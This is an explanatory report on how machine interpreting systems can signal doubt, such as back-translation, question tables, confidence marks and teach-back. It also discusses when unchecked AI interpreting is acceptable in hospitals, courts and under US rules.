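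Asking for confirmation when confidence is low works only if the system's confidence scores are calibrated. If the system gives "fifty" a confidence of 99% when words with that score are right only 80% of the time, it won't ask, even though the dose has a 20% chance of being wrong.

Calibration can differ between languages, so one threshold may not suit every user. In *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors*, Hernandez, Luna and colleagues (2026) describe a study they have not yet run. They plan to measure calibration separately for French and Spanish before deciding when their system should interrupt, and to count the cases in which an interruption leads someone to replace a correct word with a wrong one.

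Asking for a repeat doesn't always help either. In the nurse's noisy room, context favoured "fifty" by 9 to 1 and the sound favoured "fifteen" by 3 to 1. If the system treats her repeat as a new sentence, the odds are the same and it writes "fifty" again. If it combines the evidence from both attempts, and the noise affects them independently, the sound favours "fifteen" by 9 to 1 and the two words tie. She would have to say it a third time for "fifteen" to reach 75%.

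### What can run live and what can wait

In a live conversation, a warning has to arrive within a second or two, before the other person acts on the words or the talk moves on. Word probabilities are ready as soon as the recogniser writes a word, and Jia and Van hamme's correction adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per utterance. A second recogniser can run at the same time as the first, although this takes more computing power.

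Other checks need more speech before they can run. Jasiński and colleagues' detector uses the decoder's activity over a whole clip, and quality estimation needs both a sentence and its translation. In consecutive mode, an app could run these checks before it speaks, but in simultaneous mode the listener may already have heard the start of the sentence.

Checking a long list of facts suits written notes better, because it can run between the end of the consultation and the doctor's signature. If 18 of 100 draft notes have an omission, the share that physicians reported in Taylor and colleagues' study, the single prompt would flag about seven of these and five of the other 82, at the rates Fox and colleagues measured. Rereading those 12 notes is manageable, but the prompt would miss about 11 notes with omissions.

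Later checks can also use more context, as the Gemini misunderstanding detector did. A hospital could check a day's interpreted consultations overnight and phone any patient who may have heard the wrong dose, though some would already have taken it. The hospital would have to keep the recordings until the check was done, because without them neither software nor a person can compare the translation with what the nurse said.

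## Which ways of showing doubt help a listener who cannot judge the output?

People who can't read a translation judge it more accurately when they can compare its meaning with the original than when software only highlights possible errors. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) reports a test of this with 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each person read 20 pieces of COVID-19 advice in English, each with a Spanish translation, and decided whether the Spanish was safe to share with a neighbour. The translations contained deliberate changes, some trivial and some serious. Five bilingual annotators had judged ten of them safe to share and ten in need of review.

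Participants first decided with only the two texts in front of them. They then saw the same translation with one of four aids and decided again:

- Error highlights coloured the parts of the Spanish that a quality estimation model had judged wrong.
- An explanation from a language model assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish translated back into English.
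- A question table listed two or three questions about the English text. Each had one answer from the original and one from the back-translation, in orange if they matched and blue if they didn't.

If a translation turned a nurse's "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", the table might include the question "How much should the patient take?" and show "fifteen" beside "fifty".

| Aid | Final decisions that were right | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
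|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Every aid except the highlights clearly helped people decide better than they did unaided. The question table did significantly better than the explanation and the highlights, but its lead over back-translation could be due to chance, since only about 18 people used each aid.

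Ki and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 18.7% with back-translation, 16.1% with the question table and 9.3% with the explanation. Their average gain for all four aids, 8.3%, is hard to reconcile with these figures, possibly because the paper mixes percentages with percentage points. The final accuracies in the table are safer to rely on.

Participants abandoned more correct decisions after seeing the explanation than after seeing any other aid. They still rated it as helpful as the question table and back-translation, and all three scored 4.39 out of 5. A company that chose an aid based on user preference could easily choose the wrong one.

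With every aid except the explanation, people were better at approving good translations than at stopping bad ones. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore the more dangerous kind, where someone decides to share a translation that needs review.

These results apply to a sender checking written text with time to think. The whole task typically took 15 minutes, or about 45 seconds per translation, which is far too long to spend on every sentence of a conversation. Participants also had no one waiting for a reply.

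The highlights may have done badly partly because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. A listener reading translated captions would see the highlights on words in her own language. Ki and colleagues didn't test people in that position, and they point out that back-translation wouldn't suit them. If the nurse's words are translated back into English, a patient who doesn't read English still can't tell what the nurse said.

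### How back-translation works, and how it fails

Suppose a nurse says "take fifteen milligrams" to a Spanish-speaking patient, and an app transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The app puts "cincuenta" (fifty) in the Spanish translation, then translates the Spanish back into English and shows it to the nurse. She reads "take fifty milligrams", sees the mistake and corrects it.

The check can fail if the second translation contains an error that hides the first. In the Kansas traffic stop, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" was translated back into English as "Can I find the car", which revealed the problem. If the software had translated "buscar" as "search", which is also possible, Trooper Wolting would have seen his own question again and had no reason to doubt the Spanish.

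Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. Fantinuoli gives the example of the Italian phrase "in bocca al lupo", which means "good luck" but literally refers to a wolf's mouth. If an app translated "good luck" into this phrase and then translated it back literally, the speaker might reject a good translation.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, alongside Google Translate's Chinese versions. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation or a quality estimation model's label for how much of the meaning was intact.

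Back-translation was much better than a quality label at exposing dangerous errors. When instructions for taking two antibiotics were mistranslated, 94% of the physicians who saw a back-translation rejected the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw a quality label. For a sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Bilingual physicians had rated one translation about epilepsy drugs as life-threatening, and 97% of the physicians with a back-translation made the right decision about it, compared with 80% of those with a quality label.

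But back-translation didn't improve the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues scored the decisions, rewarding confident right ones and penalising confident wrong ones. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations. Physicians with quality labels did better than those with back-translations on good translations, but worse on bad ones. We would expect this if some good Chinese sentences were translated back into poor English.

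In the later Spanish experiment, back-translation did improve decisions overall, and people who used it were better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones. The two studies differed in language, errors and participants, among other things. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that the return translation from Spanish was cleaner, so it raised fewer false suspicions but also made bad translations look less alarming.

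Back-translation can also make people too confident. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and others in which people wrote messages about a hotel booking in a language they didn't speak. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident in the translation but didn't improve its quality.

In a live conversation, the timing of the check also matters. If the app shows the back-translation while speaking to the patient, the conversation doesn't slow down, but the patient hears "fifty" before the nurse can react. If the app waits for approval, the nurse has to read every message before the patient hears it. An app could wait for approval only on messages with a dose, a date or a decision, as long as it can detect them.

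A quicker option is to show the nurse a transcript of her own words. She could see "fifty" in English without waiting for a second translation. But the transcript exposes only speech recognition errors. These caused most of the strongest system's major errors in the prepared speech that Ding used, but few in the interview.

### Do marks on doubtful words help?

Captions can mark doubt with a wavy underline beneath any word with a low confidence score. A reader can see it without waiting and ask about the word. The evidence that this helps is weak, mainly because the scores are poor at finding errors.

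Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, 41% to 55% of the words marked for low confidence were wrong, and the marks covered 36% to 64% of the wrong words. Words the recogniser left out had no score, so they weren't included. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the threshold that worked best for each recording, which a live product can't know in advance.

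Thirty-six German speakers then corrected transcripts while listening to the audio once. In transcripts with no marks they removed 47% of the errors, compared with 48% when there was a moderate number of marks and 45% when there were many. With moderate marking, participants were more likely to change a marked error than an unmarked one, but they corrected about the same number in total as with no marks, so the marks may have drawn attention away from the other errors.

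None of these participants had a hearing impairment, and they could compare the words with the sound. A deaf reader usually can't, so a mark of doubt may be more useful to her, but she will also find it harder to tell when the mark is wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier research on marked captions, some of it with deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. People were very interested in the idea, but in one study they found the marks neither useful nor disruptive, and in another some preferred plain text after trying the marks. In one study, highlighting words that were probably right, so that readers could concentrate on them, improved comprehension and confidence. Other researchers found no significant benefit from coloured text.

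There is more agreement about what the marks should look like. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), deaf and hard-of-hearing students helped design captions for augmented-reality glasses. The students preferred red squiggly lines because they already knew them from word processors. In a 2017 study that the paper cites, people liked italics, underlining and bold yellow text. But a familiar mark could mislead people if they think it marks a spelling mistake, or assume that any word without a line is correct.

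Marking doubtful words can lead listeners to assume that the unmarked words are correct. Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2008 study of dictation software in which shading doubtful words helped people find errors only when the confidence scores were accurate. Users tended to trust the shading even when it was wrong. If captions underline doubtful words but show a nurse's dose incorrectly as "fifty" with no underline, the patient may trust the wrong dose more than she would with plain captions.

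### Pictures for doubtful words

Hernandez and colleagues propose an interface for words the speech recogniser is unsure of. It would show the alternatives as text, let the listener replay the sound, and sometimes add a picture of each possible meaning. A picture of a dog could help someone choose between the Spanish words "perro" (dog) and "pero" (but).

This is a plan from November 2026 and has not yet been tested. The planned test would compare a plain transcript with one that adds written alternatives and one that adds both written alternatives and pictures. It would measure whether people recover the speaker's meaning and how long that takes.

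The main worry about the proposed interface is that a picture could make an error more convincing. The French words "sans" (without), "sang" (blood) and "cent" (hundred) sound the same, but only blood is easy to draw. If the interface illustrates only that word, listeners may choose it because it has a picture. Pictures are also little help with negation or with words such as "before" and "after", so the interface would mostly rely on text and replay for these. A patient could therefore see a picture for "tablet" but none for the "not" in "do not take".

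### Asking the speaker to repeat something

A system can ask the speaker to repeat the doubtful words instead of showing doubt to the listener. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents a system that does this while someone is talking. The system quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks what the speaker said in between.

The system is trained to interrupt where repeating the words clearly is likely to help. Asking about two words that sound identical is of little use, because they will sound the same when repeated. At a setting where 70% of its flags were right, the system found about a third of the errors in recordings of office meetings.

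They then simulated the speakers' replies. The system removed 23% of the word errors in the meetings when a clear synthetic voice repeated the words, and 16% when the reply was the original speech from a microphone close to the speaker. The starting word error rate was 30%, so these reductions would bring it to about 23% and 25%.

These results put a heavy burden on the speaker. The researchers counted each interruption as one unit of burden and each repeated word as a twentieth of a unit. The total was about six units a minute, which could mean five interruptions with the speaker repeating four words each time. At about two units a minute, the system did little better than a language model that corrected the transcript without asking anyone.

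Few people would tolerate five interruptions a minute in a meeting. A clinic could instead limit requests to words where an error would matter, such as doses, but Parashar and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that the system might interrupt people more often if the recogniser handles their accent or speaking style poorly.

The system may also mishandle real replies. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) gives two examples from a system that asks several follow-up questions. In one, the questions reduced the word error rate of a garbled financial statement from 41.0% to 2.4%. In the other, the user spelled out the name "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still wrote "Zoe". Two examples can't show which result is more common, but the second shows that asking doesn't help if the system can't use the answer.

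### Letting someone else correct the captions

A person who can hear the speech and read the captions can catch errors that the software doesn't mark as doubtful. Wu and Jain (2026) tested this in *EvolveCaptions* with 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers, whose speech Whisper often transcribed badly, and six hearing partners. As each speaker read a script aloud on a video call, the partner either corrected words in the live captions, which turned them yellow, or marked them as doubtful, which turned them red. The speaker could accept a correction, change it or restore the original.

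The system then used the corrections to write short practice sentences. The speaker recorded them, and the system retrained Whisper on that person's voice. After four rounds, the word error rate had fallen for all 12 speakers, and the median had dropped from 49.5% to 34.5%. They had typically recorded about four and a half minutes of speech.

This improvement came from retraining, so it doesn't show how much the live corrections helped anyone follow the conversation. Hearing partners made about 72 corrections or marks per session. At the study's error rates, the speakers' scripts would have produced roughly 1,000 wrong words over the four correction rounds. Even if some corrections covered several words, the partners probably left most errors alone. One partner marked doubtful words and fixed them later, while another focused on recurring mistakes.

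Some participants found the work tiring, and several said they would do it for an important meeting but not for a casual chat. Some speakers also worried that a partner might change the meaning of their words. Wu and Jain's design gives the speaker the final say, but a speaker who is busy talking may not notice a wrong correction.

The method depends on someone who understands both the speech and the text. For captions in the same language, this can be a hearing colleague. For machine interpreting, it has to be a bilingual person, who could often interpret the conversation herself. The method is more realistic in a large meeting, where one bilingual colleague could correct captions for everyone.

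### Showing "Unknown Speaker" instead of guessing a name

Captions can also show doubt about who is speaking. None of the five interpreting systems that Ding tested showed in its output when the speaker changed. A system that adds names needs a way to handle voices it hasn't identified.

In *VocalEyes*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built captions for augmented-reality glasses that label each new voice "Unknown Speaker". When the speaker says something like "my name is Lily Chen", the system links the voice to that name, uses the name in later captions and corrects the labels in the meeting record. A separate green marker points to the face whose mouth is moving.

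Twenty people wore the glasses in scripted meetings with three actors and were asked at random moments who was speaking. They were right 47.2% of the time with plain captions, 62.0% with the face marker, and 71.5% with names and a card showing the speaker's details. Accuracy was 82.0% with names and the marker together and 87.3% with the card added, although the difference between these two could be due to chance.

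Names and face markers therefore help people follow a conversation. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the "Unknown Speaker" label, because it didn't test a version that guessed a name from the start. Even with this precaution, the system identified the speaker correctly 88.0% of the time, so about one utterance in eight had a wrong or missing identification.

The participants all had typical hearing and the room was quiet, so they could also use the actors' voices. Deaf users might benefit more from the names, but Wang and colleagues have not tested this. The system also discards any stretch of speech shorter than 1.5 seconds to reduce noise. A quick "yes" or "no" could therefore disappear from the captions, with no "Unknown Speaker" label to show that somebody answered.

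### What interpreters do when they are unsure

Interpreters who miss a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, tell the listener that they missed something, or use a more general expression. For example, an interpreter who doesn't catch the name of a drug can ask the nurse to repeat it or, if she can't interrupt, say "the medicine". Fantinuoli describes these repairs, along with rephrasing, simplifying and leaving things out, as part of what distinguishes professional practice.

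The best choice depends on what the interpreter missed. Replacing a drug's name with "the medicine" is safe only if the patient takes just one. It also hides the gap, whereas "I didn't catch the name of the medicine" lets the patient ask. No general term can usefully replace a dose, so the interpreter has to ask for it.

Fantinuoli argues that machine interpreting needs an equivalent layer of error management. The system would look for signs of trouble, such as noise or a sentence that doesn't fit the conversation. It would then weigh the risk of an error against the delay and choose whether to continue, express doubt, leave something out or ask for clarification. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) similarly criticizes current systems for being "rather static" and not adapting to the situation as interpreters do.

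Fantinuoli suggests, for example, telling a language model to paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or to omit the doubtful words, if speech recognition confidence is below 0.75 or estimated translation quality is below 0.6. Fantinuoli says developers would have to test the exact thresholds for each use.

In the nurse's example, the app's confidence in "fifty" was 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so it would give the wrong dose without a warning. With a slightly higher threshold, the patient would hear "approximately fifty milligrams". She would probably think the nurse was being vague about the amount, not that the app may have misheard it. Leaving out the number would be safer only if the app also told her that a number was missing.

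A spoken warning should make clear whether the app or the speaker is unsure. "The translation may have the wrong number" means something different from "the nurse isn't sure of the number". An app can also hide a speaker's doubt. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* points out that removing hesitations from dubbed speech can make the speaker sound more confident than they were. An app that deleted a patient's "um, maybe" and added its own "approximately" would hide the patient's doubt and present its own as theirs.

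Fantinuoli's paper presents an argument about design and doesn't test whether listeners understand such hedges or make better decisions with them. Fantinuoli also accepts that a product might be useful with only some of an interpreter's abilities. Error management may matter more in a medical consultation than at a large conference.

### Repeating the dose in the patient's own words

The people in the conversation can also check important details without any warning from the system. A nurse can ask the patient, "How many milligrams will you take, and when?" Health workers call this teach-back. If the patient gives the wrong dose or time, the nurse can correct it before the patient leaves.

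An open question about the dose is a better check than a yes-or-no question because the patient has to supply the number herself. She could answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" whichever dose she heard. "So you'll take fifteen milligrams?" is only slightly better, because the app could turn this "fifteen" into "fifty" too, and she would still agree.

Back-translation shows what the system produced. Asking the patient a question about her instructions also tests what she understood, and it can reveal a missing word. If the app dropped the "not" from "do not take this with alcohol", asking her what to avoid while taking the medicine would probably expose the error.

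The patient's answer passes through the same app, so this check can fail too. If she says "fifty" and the app translates it as "fifteen", the nurse will think everything is fine. That is less likely in this example, because the app's original error was to turn "fifteen" into "fifty". The app is more likely to repeat that error when the patient correctly says "fifteen". The nurse would then repeat the instruction, which wastes time but is unlikely to cause harm.

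When the answer is wrong, saying the same sentence again may produce the same error. The nurse could say "one five", or write "15 mg" and show it to the patient. Written digits avoid both speech recognition and translation, as long as the patient can read them. This also works for a date on a calendar or a price on paper. A decision is harder to write as a number, so each person may need to say what they have agreed to do.

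Teach-back takes at least one extra question and answer. The app in the Houston trial took 9.7 seconds to deliver each message, so at that speed the translations alone would add about 20 seconds. That delay is reasonable when checking a dose, but not for every sentence. None of the experiments described above tested teach-back with machine interpreting, so the case for it is inferred from how these errors happen.

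### Listeners without a screen

Coloured words and question tables are no use to someone who is listening through earphones, is on an ordinary phone call or can't see. The system could instead speak a warning, play a tone, or use a different voice for its own comments. A tone is quick, but the listener has to know what it means and can't tell which word it refers to. A spoken warning such as "I may have misheard the number" is clearer but takes a second or two.

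The delay from a spoken warning is manageable when people take turns. In simultaneous interpreting, the speaker keeps talking during the warning, so the system has to delay or shorten what comes next. Too many warnings could cause new omissions. Speaking only the most serious warnings and saving the others for a transcript would be a reasonable compromise, but a listener who never sees the transcript would miss the others.

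The app can instead check aloud with the speaker. Before translating a dose for the patient, it could ask the nurse in English, "Did you say fifty milligrams?" The nurse can correct an error that the patient could only worry about. But the app will ask only if its confidence is low enough to trigger the question or if it checks every dose.

### What Apple and Zoom show users

Current products rely mostly on general warnings. Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* explains that the earphones play a translation of what the other person says, and that the user can show a translated transcript of the reply on an iPhone or play it aloud. A footnote says that the output may be inaccurate and advises users to "check important information for accuracy".

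According to Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone*, both people on a phone call hear a spoken translation, and the iPhone user can read a transcript. Both get an alert when translation starts, so they at least know that software is involved. FaceTime shows translated captions. The guide does not describe marks on doubtful words, confidence scores or automatic back-translation.

Apple's advice is sensible but hard to follow. It applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help users find the doubtful one. They also can't check a translation from a language they don't know without another source, such as a bilingual person or a written number.

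*We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that testers coped by watching the speaker's body language and glancing at the written translation. They found the translations generally accurate, but the app sometimes treated a pause as the end of a sentence and started a new text bubble, which made the text harder to follow. Body language may show that someone is annoyed or joking, but it won't reveal a wrong number, such as a dose of fifty milligrams translated as fifteen.

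InterMind, which sells a competing product, quotes Zoom's support documentation in *Zoom live translation* (2026): "translated captions may not be accurate". Zoom can also display the original and translated captions together, according to *We're introducing Zoom translated captions*, JSAP's guide for people attending a Japanese physics conference. This helps a participant who knows some of the speaker's language, and lets someone familiar with the topic spot a wrong name or number in the original captions.

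Zoom (2026) promotes its spoken translation as a way to follow a meeting without reading subtitles. This makes it easier to look at the other people, but users who stop reading can no longer notice mistakes in the original captions. If more products move from text to voice, developers will need audible warnings, for which there is the least evidence.

### Comparing the options

The "time" column describes the likely cost in a live conversation, which most of the studies didn't measure.

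| Method | Who can act on it | Errors it can expose | Cost in time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | The speaker | Changed or missing meaning, unless the return translation hides it | Reading one extra translation per message | Two experiments on written text, with mixed overall results |
| Question table | The speaker | Changed or missing facts that the questions cover | Reading several answers per message | One experiment on written text, with the best accuracy of four aids |
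| Transcript of the speaker's own words | The speaker | Speech recognition errors | A glance at the screen | Indirect, from studies of where errors begin |
| Marks on doubtful words | The reader, by asking about them | Words with low confidence, but not missing words | Very little | Several studies, mostly showing little or no benefit |
| Pictures for doubtful words | The listener | Confusions between things that are easy to draw | Unknown | Untested proposal |
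| Request to repeat doubtful words | The speaker | Words misheard because of poor sound | Up to about five interruptions a minute | Simulated replies only |
| Corrections by another participant | Someone who understands both speech and captions | Any error that person notices | Constant attention from one person | One small study with scripted speech |
| "Unknown Speaker" until a name is known | The reader | Missing speaker identity | Almost none | Names helped 20 hearing people; the label alone is untested |
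| Repeating details in one's own words | Both people | Wrong or missing doses, dates and decisions | One extra question and answer | Good reasons, but no direct test with machine interpreting here |
| Spoken warning | The listener, or the speaker if the app asks for confirmation | Anything the system recognises as doubtful | A second or two, plus any reply | Design proposals only |

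## When is unchecked AI acceptable, and who decides?

The main argument for letting AI interpret unchecked is that a human interpreter often can't be there in time. *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026) describes the demand at one large Dublin hospital. Nearly all of St James's 9,382 bookings in 2025 required the interpreter to come in person, and most took less than an hour. Ukrainian accounted for about 20% of bookings and Russian for 17%.

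In July 2026 St James's asked technology companies to quote for a tool that frontline staff could use immediately when they urgently needed to make themselves understood. Staff would also use it in short appointments for quick questions about a patient's medical history.

Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, booked interpreters 10,793 times in 17 months, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times*. The bookings covered 64 languages, and no hospital could keep interpreters for all of them on site overnight.

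Courts are short of interpreters too. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Low pay and stress make it hard to recruit and keep them.

Going without an interpreter also harms people. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which adult patients who didn't share a language with the staff treating them had higher odds of returning to hospital or the emergency department after treatment. The gap was smaller when they had access to verified interpreting. This is good evidence of the harm, but it doesn't show that an app would prevent it.

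Relatives who interpret can cause problems that an app doesn't. When the US health department published its current language rules in the Federal Register (2024), it warned that untrained interpreters make more errors and are more likely to breach confidentiality. Children are especially prone to leaving things out and adding their own opinions. Some commenters on the rules also worried that abusive partners could control what a patient tells the doctor. In that case, an app might be the better choice even if the partner speaks both languages well.

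Some health services are already trying the technology. In August 2024, two emergency departments in Northern Ireland were piloting a handheld device that covers up to 108 languages, according to Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024). At Monash Health in Melbourne, 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. The service began testing live AI translation in ten languages in its hospitals and clinics in 2026, according to Lagonsin's *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (2026).

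Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation*, a December Irish Times column, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That is plausible if emergency care is the hardest test of accuracy, but it is also where an imperfect app is easiest to justify, because the alternative may be a dangerous delay. A clinic that books patients three weeks ahead has time to find an interpreter, so the same error rate could be acceptable in the emergency department at 3 am but not in the clinic.

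### The case against routine use

Critics mostly accept that a machine can be better than nothing. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) objects to AI as a routine substitute for qualified interpreters, leaving aside whether it is better than having none. She worries that hospitals would come to treat a lower standard of care as normal for patients who don't speak English.

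In her example, a patient at an ordinary appointment uses an idiom for occasional chest tightness. The app translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", so the doctor assumes the symptom is harmless and postpones further tests. A trained interpreter would ask what the patient meant. The example is invented, and an interpreter could also miss the idiom, but it shows how a small change in wording could delay the diagnosis of a heart problem without anyone suspecting the translation.

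Lopez Vera also argues that the errors most affect people who already get worse care. Systems have less training data for Indigenous and other less common languages, so speakers of these languages get worse translations. This fits the results for Google Translate's voice app, which did much worse in Burmese and Amharic than in Spanish. Briva-Iglesias warns that health care could become both more efficient and more unequal if AI works well only in dominant languages.

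Privacy is another concern. Many apps send speech to a company's servers, and Lopez Vera points out that patients may not know this. A patient who does know may be less willing to talk about an abortion or an infection.

### Filling a gap or replacing an interpreter

An interpreting app can reduce harm when a hospital introduces it but increase harm later if the hospital cuts its interpreters. Suppose 100 patients need an interpreter and 60 get one. Suppose also that serious misunderstandings affect 5% of patients with an interpreter, 30% with an app and 50% with neither.

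| | Interpreter | App | Neither | Serious misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 60 patients | 0 | 40 patients | 3 + 20 = 23 |
| App fills the gap | 60 patients | 40 patients | 0 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| App also replaces interpreters | 20 patients | 80 patients | 0 | 1 + 24 = 25 |

Using the app to fill the gap prevents eight misunderstandings. Each patient who then switches from an interpreter to the app adds 0.25 misunderstandings on average, so the benefit is gone once 32 of the 60 have switched. The percentages are invented, but a hospital can do the same calculation with its own figures.

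Supporters of AI interpreting usually have the second row in mind, while critics fear the third. Budgets make that fear reasonable. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on interpreting and translation and is considering AI to save money, according to *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (Murphy, 2026). A service that adopts AI for this reason saves little if it uses AI only where it had no interpreter before.

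A hospital with no interpreter in the building may still be able to reach one by video. TechCentral.ie's *Limerick firm unveils translation device to break down barriers in healthcare* describes a device, already used in 18 hospitals in Britain, that connects patients to human interpreters on a screen. Since most bookings at St James's were for interpreters in person, video might fill some of the gap there, but only when someone who speaks the language is free. For rare languages, hospitals sometimes need two interpreters, for example one between Zapotec (an Indigenous language of Mexico) and Spanish and another between Spanish and English. The US health department accepts this but acknowledges that it can make the interpreting less accurate.

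### Can anyone tell in advance which conversations are low-risk?

Most proposals reserve AI for low-risk conversations, but a conversation can become high-risk within a sentence. St James's wanted a tool for quick questions about medical history. One such question is "Are you allergic to anything?", and a wrong answer could kill the patient. In Lopez Vera's example, the appointment was routine until the patient mentioned her chest, and the translation hid the reason to stop treating it as routine.

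The risk of an interpreting error is easier to predict for what staff say than for what patients say. A receptionist giving directions to the X-ray department knows that an error will delay the patient by a few minutes. A nurse who asks "How are you today?" doesn't know whether the patient will mention the weather or a suicide attempt.

### Does the US health-care rule cover live speech?

The most detailed official rule applies to American hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the regulation 45 CFR 92.201, was up to date to July 20, 2026. It requires these organisations to offer a qualified interpreter, free of charge, whenever the patient needs interpreting. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review it when any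 of three conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The rule refers to "underlying text" and "source documents", which suits a leaflet better than a conversation. But eCFR's *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", "sometimes with an option for audio input or output", which fits a system that turns speech into text and back. The health department also stated in its explanation of the rule that the definition covers speech.

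So the rule probably covers most interpreting apps, though the department's explanation is not part of the regulation. End-to-end systems that turn speech directly into speech are harder to call "text-based". A hospital using one would still have to offer a qualified interpreter.

A translator can correct a leaflet before a patient reads it, but can review live speech only after the patient has heard it. The department addresses this with the example of an ambulance worker who has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help. It may be reasonable for the worker to use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The rule treats relatives similarly. An untrained adult or even a child can interpret in an emergency if no qualified interpreter is immediately available, and the interpreter who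 arrives must confirm or add to what that person conveyed.

The federal framework neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI as a qualified interpreter, according to *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a law firm's analysis. But a qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follow professional ethics, and Nguyen concludes that AI can't in practice replace a qualified person where patients need meaningful access. The definition also requires the ability to interpret "without changes, omissions, or additions", a standard that human interpreters don't always meet either.

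Patients have some say. They can refuse language help or ask for an accompanying adult to interpret. They have to make that request in private, with a qualified interpreter present, so that the companion can't make it for them. The rule has no similar procedure for a patient who would prefer an app.

Where human review isn't required, the department recommends warning patients that a machine translation may contain errors. It repeated this advice in a December 2024 letter, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), which states that it doesn't bind the public. Nguyen reports that Texas requires health providers to disclose their use of AI, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, which was before the state senate in May 2026, would exclude AI used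 without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter.

### The Justice Department's push for machine translation

Federal policy outside health care has moved towards fewer language services and more AI. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 requiring agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on the subject in April, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In July the department suspended the government's language-access website, promised new guidance within 180 days and told agencies to consider offering some services only in English.

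Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that the same July memo encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", partly to save money.

The order and memo apply only to federal agencies and don't change the duties of organisations that receive federal money, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out. A hospital that receives federal money therefore can't rely on the memo and must still have a person check machine translations, even though the government encourages federal benefits offices to use them.

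### Consent through a phone in Pennsylvania

American courts have rejected consent to a police search when a machine translation left doubt about whether the driver understood. Three years after the Kansas ruling on Omar Cruz-Zamora, a Pennsylvania appeals court reached a similar result in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2021). The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on a blog for interpreters, recounts the case.

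State trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on December 12, 2018. Carmenates indicated that he spoke only Spanish, which Hoy didn't speak. They passed Hoy's phone back and forth, recording what they wanted to say and waiting for Google Translate. Some of Carmenates's long answers produced no translation. The translation of another included the words "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat".

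Hoy used the app to get what he took for permission to search the luggage and then the vehicle. There were professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his patrol car, but he didn't use them. The trial court excluded the evidence. On December 14, 2021, the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld that decision, finding that Carmenates had not knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily consented.

In Kansas the translation looked normal and the answers seemed to fit, but in Pennsylvania some of the output was plainly nonsense, so Hoy had reason to doubt the rest. In both cases the courts made the prosecution bear the consequences of the bad translation. This gives police a reason to use better methods, but it helps only people who challenge the search. A driver who misunderstands the same question but has nothing illegal in the car has little reason to go to court.

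### What the ITU allows in its meetings

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, has ruled out AI interpreting for formal meetings for now. ITU's *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025) explains that quality was not good enough for negotiations, or for highly technical or sensitive content. ITU tried Wordly and Interprefy at informal events in 2023 and 2024. Delegates found the output acceptable for general information in most languages but not in Arabic. ITU did not formally score the output, and none of the companies it contacted could give it an objective evaluation of their product's quality.

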